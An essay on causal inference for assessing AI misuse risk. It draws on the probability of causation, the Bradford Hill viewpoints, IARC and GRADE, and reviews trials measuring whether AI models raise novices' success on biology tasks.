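The claim that "the capability caused four successes" is incomplete until someone specifies what would have been there instead. In *The Probability of Causation*, Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017) give the example of Ann, who takes two aspirins for a headache. She might instead have taken no aspirin, three aspirins or paracetamol. They call the alternative chosen for comparison the "counterfactual foil".

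An AI capability can be compared with several foils, or alternatives. In the running example of 10,000 attackers, four need the model. Suppose that three of them need its dangerous skill and the fourth needs only its ordinary help with translation. Suppose also that two of the four are novices, and that two of the other ten successful attackers could have succeeded without this model only by getting the same skill from a rival model.

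| Intervention | Successes | Successes prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 0 |
| Withdraw the model | 10 | 4 |
| Remove the skill from this model | 11 | 3 |
| Block novices from this model | 12 | 2 |
| Remove the skill from every AI model | 9 | 5 |

All of these figures are correct. A developer deciding whether to train the skill out of its model needs the figure of 3, and a government considering a rule for all developers needs the 5. Someone who reports "the effect of the capability" without specifying the intervention could be off by more than a factor of two.

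An experiment won't necessarily reveal the problem. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines give an invented example in which total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, one that causes heart disease and one that prevents it. A person can have a "medium" total with a lot of either kind and little of the other. The risk of heart disease is 80 percent if the harmful kind is high and 10 percent if the protective kind is high. A trial of a drug that brings people to "medium" would find whichever risk that drug produces, and the results wouldn't show that another drug could bring people to the same total with the other risk.

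A model's score on a test of dangerous skills combines results for different abilities, so the same drop in score can have quite different effects on attacks. For example, two developers could each lower the score from 70 to 50 percent, one by removing explanations that novices need and the other by removing shortcuts that save experts time.

Epidemiologists have argued over a similar case for years. Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman objected to the claim that obesity shortens life, because a person could reach the same weight through diet or through exercise and have a different risk of death in each case. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* lists them among the researchers who hold that a variable is suitable for causal study only if interventions on it are well defined.

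Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replied that do(obesity) means the smallest hypothetical change that sets obesity itself and leaves everything else alone, however anyone might bring it about in practice. He compares obesity to smoking, which governments can't simply stop but can try to reduce by restricting cigarette advertising. Researchers still want to know the effect of smoking itself, because if it had no effect on cancer, no campaign against smoking would reduce cancer.

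Pearl's argument carries over to AI in one respect. If a skill makes no difference to whether attacks succeed, safeguards that work only by removing the skill are a waste of money. But Pearl also grants that a partly specified action, such as "exercise at least half an hour each day", has a range of effects, and "remove the capability" is at least as vague. Cartwright's objection to the do-operator also applies here, because people choosing a policy want to know what would happen if it were implemented, including its side effects. For example, blocked novices may borrow an account, and training away one skill may damage others. Choosing between safeguards therefore requires estimating the effect of each safeguard.

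### Necessity and sufficiency

Suppose we have settled on one intervention, withdrawing the model. Statisticians then give each attacker two potential outcomes, the result with the model and the result without it. There are four kinds of attacker:

| Kind of attacker | Number, if the model never prevents a success |
|---|---|
| Succeeds either way | 10 |
| Succeeds only with the model | 4 |
| Succeeds only without the model | 0 |
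| Fails either way | 9,986 |

In *Probabilities of Causation* (2013, originally 2000), Tian and Pearl use potential outcomes to define two quantities that people conflate in ordinary talk about causes. Here, C is access to the model, E is success, and E₁ and E₀ are an attacker's outcomes with and without the model.

The probability of necessity is the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the exposure, given that both occurred:

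PN = P(E₀ is failure, given C and E)

The probability of sufficiency is the probability that the exposure would have produced the harm, given that neither occurred:

PS = P(E₁ is success, given not-C and not-E)

Two assumptions make it possible to calculate both from success rates. One is that exposure is unconfounded, so that people with and without the model would have had the same success rates in the same circumstances. A coin toss would ensure this on average. The other is monotonicity, which epidemiologists call "no prevention": nobody who would have succeeded without the model fails because of it. If p₁ and p₀ are the success rates with and without the model, then

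PN = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁ = 0.0004 ÷ 0.0014 = 4/14, or about 0.29

PS = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ (1 − p₀) = 0.0004 ÷ 0.9990, or about 0.0004

The table gives the same answers. Of the 14 people who succeed with the model, four would have failed without it. Of the 9,990 who fail without it, the same four would have succeeded with it.

The model is therefore a cause of successful attacks, and four people succeed only because they have it, but giving it to someone who would otherwise fail changes the result about once in 2,500 cases. That figure covers only people who attempt an attack. Sufficiency would be far lower among all users of a popular model, most of whom never attack anybody.

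Necessity can be high while sufficiency is low. Under the same two assumptions, the lung cancer risks that Crispo and colleagues estimated for German men give a probability of necessity of about 0.96 and a probability of sufficiency of about 0.14. The reverse is true of a firing squad, where each bullet is nearly sufficient for the death but almost none is necessary, because the others would have killed the prisoner anyway.

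Courts care about necessity because it concerns a harm that has already happened. Tian and Pearl recommend sufficiency for policy, which concerns people not yet exposed. A developer should still multiply the probability of sufficiency by the number of people exposed, since 0.0004 is small for one attacker but gives 400 expected harms for a million.

The formula for necessity is the same as the formula for the excess fraction. Tian and Pearl complain that epidemiologists often call that fraction "attributable" without stating the assumptions that would justify the word.

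### Without the no-prevention assumption

A model might make some attackers fail, for instance by giving them wrong advice. Let *a* be the number who would succeed either way. The totals for each row and column are known, so *a* determines every other number in the table:

| | Succeed without the model | Fail without the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed with the model | *a* | 14 − *a* | 14 |
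| Fail with the model | 10 − *a* | 9,976 + *a* | 9,986 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The number of people in each group can't be negative, so *a* lies between 0 and 10. If *a* is 10, the model prevented no successes, and four of the 14 successful attackers needed it. If *a* is 0, the model prevented ten attacks that would have succeeded without it and enabled 14 others, so all 14 successful attackers needed it. The probability of necessity is (14 − *a*) ÷ 14, which ranges from 4/14 to 1. The probability of sufficiency is (14 − *a*) ÷ 9,990, which ranges from about 0.0004 to 0.0014.

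These are the Tian-Pearl bounds for unconfounded exposure. For necessity, the general formula is

max(0, 1 − p₀/p₁) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀)/p₁)

For a rare harm, the upper bound on the probability of necessity is nearly always 1, because almost no one would suffer the harm without the exposure. Tian and Pearl proved that the bounds are sharp, meaning that no analysis of the same data could narrow them without a further assumption.

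In this derivation, each attack that the model ruins raises the probability of necessity by 1/14. The total without the model stays at ten, so one more of the 14 successes must have depended on the model. A developer who argues that its model misleads many attackers unintentionally implies that the successful attackers were more likely to have needed it.

### Why a perfect trial does not settle it

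With enough participants, a randomised trial can estimate the totals of 14 and 10 as precisely as needed, but it can't determine *a*, because nobody can observe the same attempt both with and without the model. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Testing everyone twice would not solve it, because people remember on the second attempt what they learned on the first, and the target may have changed.

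Dawid and colleagues show that it is harder to determine whether a treatment caused a particular outcome than to estimate its effect in advance. In an invented trial, 30 percent of people with headaches recover after taking aspirin and 12 percent recover without it. This is enough information for Ann to decide whether to take aspirin. But if she has already taken it and recovered, the trial data can only show that the probability that the aspirin caused her recovery is between 60 and 100 percent.

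Other kinds of information can narrow the interval. Suppose ten of the 10,000 attackers are experts. All ten succeed with the model, and nine succeed without it. Among the remaining 9,990, four succeed with it and one without. Since no expert fails with the model, it caused no expert's attack to fail, and exactly one expert needed it. It caused at most one novice's attack to fail, so three or four novices needed it. The overall probability of necessity now lies between 4/14 and 5/14, but it is 0.1 for a successful expert and at least 0.75 for a successful novice. Knowing the steps between cause and effect can also help. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that even an incomplete causal graph can tighten the bounds.

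Records of what people choose for themselves can sometimes settle the matter when added to a trial. Tian and Pearl invent a drug that kills 16 in every 1,000 patients in a trial, compared with 14 in every 1,000 who go without. The excess fraction is only 12.5 percent. But among patients who make their own choice, two of 1,000 users die and 28 of 1,000 non-users do. If none of those 2,000 people had taken the drug, the trial implies that 1.4 percent, or 28, would have died. The 28 dead non-users already account for all of them. So both of the users who died would have lived without the drug, and the probability of necessity is 1. In symbols, even when exposure is confounded,

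PN ≥ (P(E) − P(E₀)) ÷ P(C and E) = (0.015 − 0.014) ÷ 0.001 = 1

where P(E₀) here means the probability of death if nobody takes the drug. The trial was misleading because the terminally ill avoided the drug when they had a choice. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers. The method also needs both sets of data to describe the same population, which would be hard to arrange for AI misuse, since volunteers in a laboratory are not attackers.

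### If the outcome is partly chance

The four kinds of attacker exist only if there is a fact about what each person would have achieved without the model. The statistician Philip Dawid has long doubted that there always is. According to *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025), which traces the dispute, Dawid holds that a claim about what would have happened to one person is meaningless when nothing real determines the outcome. If an attack succeeds but nothing beforehand determined that it would, then on his view asking whether it would have succeeded without the model is like asking whether a coin that was never tossed would have come up heads.

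According to Pearl, an outcome seems to depend on chance only because nobody recorded the details that determine it, such as a person's history and the exact timing. Tian and Pearl make an exception for quantum mechanics. Pearl's view seems reasonable for many attacks, which fail for ordinary reasons that an investigator could in principle find. However, Beckers argues that some systems, even simple ones, cannot be made deterministic by adding variables that correspond to anything real.

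The philosopher David Lewis compared chances, which avoids the need for a definite outcome. On his account, an event depends on an earlier one if its chance would have been much lower without the earlier one. If every attacker in the running example had a 0.14 percent chance of success with the model and a 0.10 percent chance without it, it is doubtful that the second chance is "much" lower, so perhaps none of the 14 successes depended on the model in Lewis's sense.

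Beckers keeps counterfactuals but drops the assumption of determinism. If a causal model includes every cause of an outcome, any remaining variation is pure chance, and the outcome is drawn again at random in the imagined world without the exposure. Watson and Beckers (2026) show in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* that, with no hidden causes, the probability of necessity is the probability of failure without the exposure. This is 0.999 in the running example, so an attack that succeeded with the AI model would almost certainly have failed without it.

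That figure is a poor measure of how much the model helps. A model that raised the chance of success from 0.1000 to 0.1001 percent would get the same 0.999. The figure reflects how rare success is, which is not what most people want to know when they ask whether a model was necessary for an attack.

Real attackers also differ in ways nobody has measured, so the simple formula rarely applies. Watson and Beckers prove that, when there are hidden causes, the original bounds hold whether or not the world is deterministic. The no-prevention assumption changes more. If the world is not deterministic, it requires that, for each kind of attacker, success is either certain with the model or impossible without it, which is hard to believe of any real attack. They propose the milder assumption that the model never lowers any attacker's chance of success. Under that assumption, necessity in the running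 example still ranges from about 0.29 to 0.999.

If exposure is unconfounded, the probability is at least 4/14, but treating 4/14 as the exact value requires a strong assumption about how attacks work. Estimating the average effect, four extra successes per 10,000 attempts, doesn't require that assumption. Dawid rejects most uses of counterfactuals but accepts such averages. A developer deciding whether to release the model can use them without knowing which four attackers needed it.

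## Standards of causal inference in medicine and toxicology

Researchers could not randomly assign people to smoke for thirty years, so they had to compare people who had chosen for themselves whether to smoke. In 1962 the US Surgeon General, Luther Terry, announced that a committee would review the results. He invited nominations from health charities, federal agencies and the tobacco industry's lobby, and accepted only people who had taken no previous stand on tobacco. The ten members reviewed more than 7,000 scientific articles, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*.

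The Surgeon General's Advisory Committee on Smoking and Health (1964) combined seven studies that had recorded the smoking habits of a total of 1,123,000 men and then counted deaths. If the men who smoked only cigarettes had died of lung cancer at the same rates as non-smokers of the same age, there would have been about 170 such deaths. There were 1,833, or 10.8 times as many, so the excess fraction (the share of deaths above the expected number) was about 91 percent.

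Smokers died of coronary artery disease at only 1.7 times the rate of non-smokers, but the disease is so common that it accounted for 45 percent of their excess deaths, against 16 percent for lung cancer. The committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men but that its role in coronary deaths was unproven. The committee still thought it "more prudent from the public health viewpoint" to assume that smoking caused those deaths than to wait for certainty.

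*Criteria for Judgment*, the report's chapter on method, states that statistics cannot prove causation, which is "a matter of judgment". The committee asked whether the association was consistent, strong and specific, whether smoking came before the disease, and whether a causal link fit what else it knew. Besides death counts, it considered pathologists' findings that abnormal cells were far more common in smokers' airways. It also considered animal experiments, in which tobacco tar caused skin cancer in mice and rabbits, although nobody had produced lung cancer in animals with it, except possibly in dogs. Genes were a possible confounder because they might influence both the smoking habit and the body's response to smoke, but the committee found no evidence that they had played an appreciable part in the rise of lung cancer since 1900.

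No member used "cause" in an absolute sense. They recognised that a disease often needs several factors at once, an idea similar to the component causes that Rothman and Greenland later described.

### Bradford Hill's nine viewpoints

In 1965 the statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who had studied smoking among British doctors, gave a lecture on when an association between two things justifies concluding that one causes the other. *The Environment and Disease* (Hill, 1965) listed nine things to consider: strength, consistency, specificity, temporality, biological gradient, plausibility, coherence, experiment and analogy.

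Austin Bradford Hill put the strength of an association first among his considerations for judging whether it is causal. In the cholera epidemic of 1854, the physician John Snow recorded 71 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied with polluted water by one London company, compared with 5 per 10,000 houses supplied with cleaner water by a rival. More than 99 percent of the houses with polluted water had no deaths, but their death rate was 14 times as high. Hill argued that the ratio of the rates is better than the absolute difference for judging whether something is a cause, though the difference is better for estimating how many people it kills.

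A large ratio is hard to explain away with a confounder. Suppose that smoking did nothing, and that some other factor multiplied the risk of lung cancer by *k*. If a share *p₁* of smokers and a smaller share *p₀* of non-smokers had the factor, the risk ratio would be

(1 + *p₁*(*k* − 1)) ÷ (1 + *p₀*(*k* − 1)),

which can never exceed *p₁* ÷ *p₀*, however large *k* is. To produce a ratio of 10.8, the factor would have to be at least 10.8 times as common among smokers. Hill thought that anything so closely tied to smoking "should be easily detectable".

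A ratio of 1.4, as in the example of 10,000 attackers, would give much less protection if it came from records of people who chose their own tools. Suppose that well-funded groups succeed five times as often as others, and that they make up 45 percent of attackers who use the model and 25 percent of those who don't. The risk ratio is then

(1 + 0.45 × 4) ÷ (1 + 0.25 × 4) = 2.8 ÷ 2 = 1.4

even if the model is useless.

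Specificity and biological gradient also make confounding a less likely explanation. Among about a thousand nickel refiners in South Wales, 16 died of lung cancer between 1929 and 1938, compared with one expected from national rates, and 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, compared with less than one expected. Deaths from other cancers and other causes were about normal, and all the excess deaths were among men who worked in the chemical processes. General poverty or bad health would be unlikely to increase deaths from only two cancers in one group of jobs. A biological gradient means that more exposure brings more disease. Among doctors, annual lung cancer deaths per 1,000 were 0.07 for non-smokers, 0.57 for those who smoked up to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for those who smoked 15 to 24, and 2.27 for those who smoked more.

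Consistency guards against flukes and errors specific to one study, but only if the studies use different methods. Hill borrowed an example in which doctors ask ulcer patients about recent domestic crises and compare their answers with those of hernia patients. A man whose wife has just left him must still go to hospital with a perforated ulcer, but he can put off a hernia operation. Every repeat of this study would wrongly suggest that crises cause ulcers. Temporality, the requirement that the cause come first, can also be hard to check. A diet may lead to a disease, or the early stages of the disease may change what people eat.

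Plausibility, coherence and analogy all draw on outside knowledge. Hill was wary of demanding plausibility because it depends on what biologists know at the time. A nineteenth-century essayist, for example, dismissed as absurd the idea that a traveller might catch typhus from vermin on other passengers, but typhus does spread in roughly that way. Coherence requires only that a causal interpretation not seriously conflict with known facts. Analogy lets investigators accept weaker evidence when they have seen something similar before, as doctors had after thalidomide caused birth defects.

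Hill said that experiment may give the strongest support for causation. He mainly meant observing what happens when someone removes the suspected cause. The nickel refinery changed its processes in 1923, for reasons unrelated to cancer, and nobody who started work there afterwards had developed nasal cancer by the time of Hill's lecture.

Hill denied that anyone could lay down "hard-and-fast rules of evidence" for causation, and said that none of his nine viewpoints was indispensable, though many later writers consider temporality essential. Teachers nonetheless turned his list into a checklist, and *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* argues that it came without any method for deciding when an item is satisfied or how to combine the results. Using the list to rule out a cause is a worse mistake. *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence* points out that Hill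 never meant a factor's failure on some of the nine to do that. Hill also warned against dismissing a cause because the association looks slight, giving the example that few people who carry the meningococcus bacterium get meningitis.

### How IARC classifies cancer hazards

*Guidance on the use of the weight of evidence approach* notes that rating systems often take their factors from Hill. These systems also add rules for combining the factors. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, asks expert panels to judge three streams of evidence: studies of cancer in people, animal experiments, and evidence about mechanisms, such as whether a substance damages DNA.

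IARC (2019) classifies human evidence as "sufficient" when it shows a positive association and the panel can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. If a causal interpretation is credible but the panel cannot rule those out, the evidence is "limited". Sufficient animal evidence usually means extra tumours in two species, or in two independent studies of one species.

| Group | Meaning | What usually puts an agent there |
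|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient human evidence; or sufficient animal evidence plus strong mechanistic evidence in exposed people |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | Two of: limited human evidence, sufficient animal evidence, strong mechanistic evidence (at least one must involve exposed people or human cells) |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Only one of those three |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Anything else |

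An agent can also enter Group 2A because strong mechanistic evidence places it in a class with known or probable carcinogens. The panel discounts animal tumours if there is strong evidence that the mechanism behind them does not operate in humans. Group 3 often means that nobody has done the research, and IARC warns against reading it as a finding of safety.

IARC groups agents by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer, not by the size of the risk. Processed meat and tobacco are both in Group 1, the category for the strongest evidence. WHO's *Cancer* (2015) cites an estimate that each 50 grams of processed meat eaten daily raises the risk of colorectal cancer by about 18 percent. It also gives estimates of 34,000 cancer deaths a year from diets high in processed meat and about a million from smoking, roughly thirty times as many.

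The American Chemistry Council's *The Revised IARC Monographs Preamble Fails to Meet Current Scientific Benchmarks* blames this approach for alarmist headlines about substances that pose very little risk. The industry group has a point about the headlines, since few readers would guess that IARC can put bacon and cigarettes in the same category. IARC still names hazards because even a low level of exposure may be widespread, and in many populations nobody has measured it. Nobody will pay for those measurements until someone has identified the hazard.

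### From hazard to risk in four steps

Regulators commonly estimate a chemical's risk in four steps. They assess whether the substance can cause the harm (hazard identification), how the probability or severity of harm changes with the dose (dose-response assessment), and how much of the substance people take in (exposure assessment). They then combine these results to estimate how much harm to expect, in whom, and with what uncertainty (risk characterisation).

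The sweetener aspartame shows why the later steps matter. IARC's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023), issued jointly with an expert committee on food additives, reported two reviews. IARC classified aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic" (Group 2B) because of limited evidence that it causes a type of liver cancer. The food committee kept its acceptable daily intake at up to 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For a 70-kilogram adult, that is 2,800 milligrams a day, or between 9 and 14 cans of diet drink at 200 to 300 milligrams each, which is far more than most people drink. The two findings are compatible because IARC assessed whether aspartame can cause cancer, while the food committee assessed how much people can safely consume.

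Toxicologists do not always find a safe dose. For example, WHO found that the data on processed meat were not good enough to tell whether one exists.

### GRADE

IARC's panels ask whether an agent can cause cancer. Doctors choosing a treatment also need to know how large its effect is and how certain that estimate is. *Facilitating healthcare decisions by assessing the certainty in the evidence* describes GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) as the most widely used system for rating that certainty. Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues (2025) explain that reviewers first specify a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. They then rate the certainty for each important outcome as high, moderate, low or very low.

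Randomised trials begin as high-certainty evidence, a rule that Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, restate. Observational studies normally begin as low because of the danger of confounding. *Guidance to Best Tools and Practices for Systematic Reviews* lists five reasons to lower a rating:

- flaws in the studies that could bias the results
- imprecise estimates
- unexplained disagreement between studies
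- indirectness, when the people, intervention or outcome differ from the ones in question
- signs that researchers left unwelcome results unpublished

Reviewers can raise a rating for a large effect, a dose-response gradient, or confounding that would have hidden the effect. The third reason applies, for example, when most attackers who use AI are beginners, but attackers who use AI still succeed more often than attackers who don't use AI.

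Observational studies start with a low rating by convention, but reviewers can change this. The review *Does immediate dentin sealing influence postoperative sensitivity* describes how these studies also start with a high rating if reviewers use ROBINS-I, a tool for judging bias in non-randomised studies, and then lose marks for each serious problem.

A scale designed to grade evidence about treatments can mislead when a trial would be unethical. *Applying the Bradford Hill Criteria for Causation to Repetitive Head Impacts* criticises an expert group that did not accept repeated blows to the head as a cause of chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a degenerative brain disease. The group had used an Oxford scale designed for clinical decisions rather than the Bradford Hill criteria. No one will randomly assign people to be hit on the head, so the evidence on this question will always fall short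 on a scale that reserves its top rating for trials.

### Do causal claims need a mechanism?

GRADE concentrates on whether an intervention makes a difference to the outcome. The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that a causal claim needs more than this. *EnviroGenomarkers* describes their view as being that one "typically needs" evidence both that the proposed cause makes a difference to the effect and that an underlying mechanism links them.

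Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. Tracing how attackers used a model can help show whether a rise in recorded attacks is due to AI or only to better detection. Comparing results with and without the model can show that a real mechanism did not change the outcome, for example because the attacker already had the same instructions.

The strict version of the thesis, that nobody can establish a causal claim without both kinds of evidence, is hard to defend. *The Russo-Williamson Theses in the social sciences* (2012) tested it against research on how institutions affect a country's unemployment rate and found that it did not hold there. Other critics think either kind of evidence can suffice if it is good enough. IARC's rules partly support this view, since sufficient human evidence puts an agent in Group 1 even without evidence about mechanism. The nickel refiners look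 like another counterexample. When Hill spoke, nobody had identified the substance responsible, but he wondered whether anyone in his audience would hesitate to accept the deaths as proof.

Whether the refinery case is a counterexample to the thesis depends on what counts as evidence of a mechanism. Nobody knew the chemistry, but it was clear that the men breathed the air at the refinery and that the cancers were in the nose and lungs. A defender of the thesis can say that this was evidence of some mechanism, even without the details. This reading makes the thesis much less demanding, but it is probably the right one, because investigators who rule out confounding "with reasonable confidence" nearly always rely on some idea of how the cause could work.

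### What carries over to AI

The four steps of risk assessment apply to AI almost unchanged. Testing a model for a dangerous capability corresponds to hazard identification. The result can be as well supported as IARC's finding on processed meat without showing whether to expect one extra attack or a thousand. The other three steps correspond to estimating how much the model's help raises an attack's chance of success, who can use that help, and how many attacks to expect as a result, though AI risk models usually divide the path from capability to harm into more steps.

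Cigarettes changed slowly enough that smoking studies begun in 1951 were still informative in 1964, but a three-year study of a chatbot could finish after its maker has replaced the model several times. Under GRADE, the result would then be indirect evidence about the current model, and reviewers would have to rate it lower. Researchers can reduce the problem by studying something that outlasts a single product, such as a level of skill at finding software flaws or a tendency to agree with distressed users. IARC similarly classifies some chemicals by the class they belong to, but it asks for strong evidence that members of the class work alike, and two models with the same test score may work differently.

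Rapid model replacement also allows a before-and-after comparison that tobacco researchers never had, because a company can change a model overnight for millions of people.

Causal inference is also harder because attackers switch tools and defenders patch software, whereas a tumour does not respond to a published risk estimate. Hill's test of removing the suspected cause worked at the refinery because the men had no other source of whatever was harming them. If a developer withdraws a model and attacks continue at the same rate, the model may have been useless to the attackers, or they may have moved to a rival model. A biological gradient is also harder to interpret. People who spend more hours with a chatbot may be in worse distress because of the conversations, or they may talk more because they are in distress. To distinguish between these explanations, investigators need to know how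 each person was doing before the long conversations began.

Hill's viewpoints start from an observed association, but for catastrophes there may be no cases to observe. Without cases, researchers cannot assess strength, consistency, specificity or gradient for the harm itself. They can still consider plausibility, coherence and analogy, but these depend heavily on the opinions of whoever applies them. Researchers can also experiment on single steps of an attack, for example by testing whether novices complete a laboratory task more often when they have a model. Such an experiment measures the model's effect on the task, but estimating its effect on deaths requires knowing everything else an attack needs.

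IARC's classification of chemicals is a useful precedent because its panels can call a chemical probably carcinogenic without enough human data to draw a conclusion. They rely on animal experiments and strong evidence from human cells, and they discount animal results that would not apply to people. Tests of AI models deserve the same scrutiny. If a model breaks into a simulated network only because the simulation has no defenders, the result is like a tumour that arises by a mechanism humans do not have. Toxicologists can also use chemicals with both animal and human results to check how well one predicts the other. AI researchers cannot check their laboratory tests this way, because there is no set of AI-assisted catastrophes to compare them with.

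Under the strict Russo-Williamson thesis, nobody could establish that a model causes catastrophes until some had happened, and decisions cannot wait for that. Hill thought the evidence needed for action should depend on how much harm a mistaken action would do. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on "relatively slight evidence", since little harm would follow if the suspicion proved false, but would want very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes. By the same reasoning, a developer needs less evidence to delay one risky feature for a month than a government needs to ban a whole class of models. The severity of the possible harm also matters. If a precaution would fully prevent a harm a thousand times as large as the burden it imposes, it is worth taking on average once the probability of that harm exceeds one in a thousand. However, evidence from analogy and partial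 experiments may not be able to distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in a million.

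## Trials that measure what access to AI adds

In a randomised trial of AI access, researchers randomly choose which participants can use a model and let all of them use any other tool. Random assignment balances the groups on average, even in factors that nobody measured, so a difference in results too large to plausibly be due to chance can be attributed to access to the model.

Without random assignment, even a large gap between groups with and without AI is hard to interpret. In NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking contest, about 73 percent of 120 teams with AI agents completed at least one challenge, compared with 46 percent of 958 human-only teams, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. But the teams were not randomly assigned, and people who can set up an AI agent for a hacking contest may be more experienced or determined than the average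 entrant, so they might have done better even without AI.

A trial solves that problem only for the people, models and tasks in it. It estimates the average effect of being offered a model, whether or not people use it well, and it can't identify which participants needed it. The groups are also only guaranteed to be balanced at the start. People may drop out because they are doing badly, and members of the control group may use a chatbot at home.

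### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, the researchers brought 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, into a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 novices to a group with AI and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off.

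The participants used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method and choose the supplies they needed from those available. Neither group could ask a person for help.

The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and an independent statistician ran the randomisation. The staff who tested the samples did not know which group had produced them. Everyone took the same four-hour course on using AI before learning their group, so coaching could not explain a difference between the groups. The participants knew which group they were in, however, because access to a chatbot cannot be hidden from the person using it. Four people in the internet group later admitted to using AI occasionally, but leaving them out did not change any of the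 conclusions.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The results for single tasks were somewhat better for AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain account by the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives these success rates:

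| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The largest gap, in growing cells, narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). It reached significance (P = 0.025) among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. That comparison is weaker because people decide whether to keep attending partly based on how it is going, so chance alone no longer determined who was in each group. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes it more likely that one result would be significant by chance.

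Because so few people finished, the researchers later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability that the true ratio was above 1. Researchers who choose a method after seeing the data may favour one that gives a more interesting answer, although here the alternative models gave similar pooled estimates. The figure happens to be close to the 1.4 in the invented example of 10,000 attackers, but it measures success at laboratory tasks, not attacks.

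The evidence on partial progress also favours AI. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They estimated the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task. The count of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it seems because the steps are not independent. Someone who never starts a task also misses every later step in it, so an early lead can be counted several times. The lead could still matter, since people who had got further might have finished if given more than eight weeks.

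Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them. Heavy users of AI were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so the trial did not show a clear biological gradient, one of Hill's nine viewpoints. But participants chose how much to use AI, and those whose cells kept dying may have asked more questions, which could hide a real benefit.

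### What "no significant difference" leaves open

The main result is too imprecise to show whether AI helps novices in a laboratory. The confidence interval includes no effect, but it also includes AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the risk ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success. A trial like this would be very unlikely to distinguish a ratio of 1.4 from no effect.

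The trial did rule out some large effects. A standard approximation puts the effect of AI between about 10 percentage points worse and 7 points better. That range excludes the 21.6-point gain the researchers had planned for and the 15-point gain that specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted (from 12 to 27 percent). Expressed as ratios, those gains are 2.1 and 2.25, which the trial does not exclude because both are below the upper limit of 2.62.

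So whether the trial is reassuring depends on the measure. METR, a research organisation that took part in it, reports that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of risk somewhat. Lowering them is reasonable for anyone who had expected AI to turn a large share of novices into competent laboratory workers. But if almost every attack fails without AI, a small gain in percentage points can still double the number that succeed.

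### Computer tasks, and a pilot at Los Alamos

In the same month, a very different result came from Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. On eight sets of biology problems done entirely at a computer, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison. *Novice Uplift?*, a newsletter critique, puts accuracy at about 5 percent without AI and 17 percent with it, so novices with AI still got most of the problems wrong. (Those rounded rates give a ratio of about 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably reflects a different way of averaging.)

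The design was weaker than that of the laboratory trial. Ten people without a science background did the written problems over two months, switching between working with and without AI from one task to the next. Comparing each person with themselves removes differences in ability, but what someone learns from a model on one task may help on the next task without it, which would shrink the measured gap. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, did coding tasks with or without AI, usually one each. Much of the evidence still comes from ten people, however many problems they answered.

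Most people who did the written problems were hourly staff who got no bonus for a good score. Zhang and colleagues argue that this gave them little reason to cheat. They may also have had little reason to work through hard problems without AI, which would make the gap look larger.

The models alone often scored higher than novices who used them. Some participants would have done better by copying a good model's answer. People may learn to use the same models better, so the measured uplift is not necessarily an upper limit.

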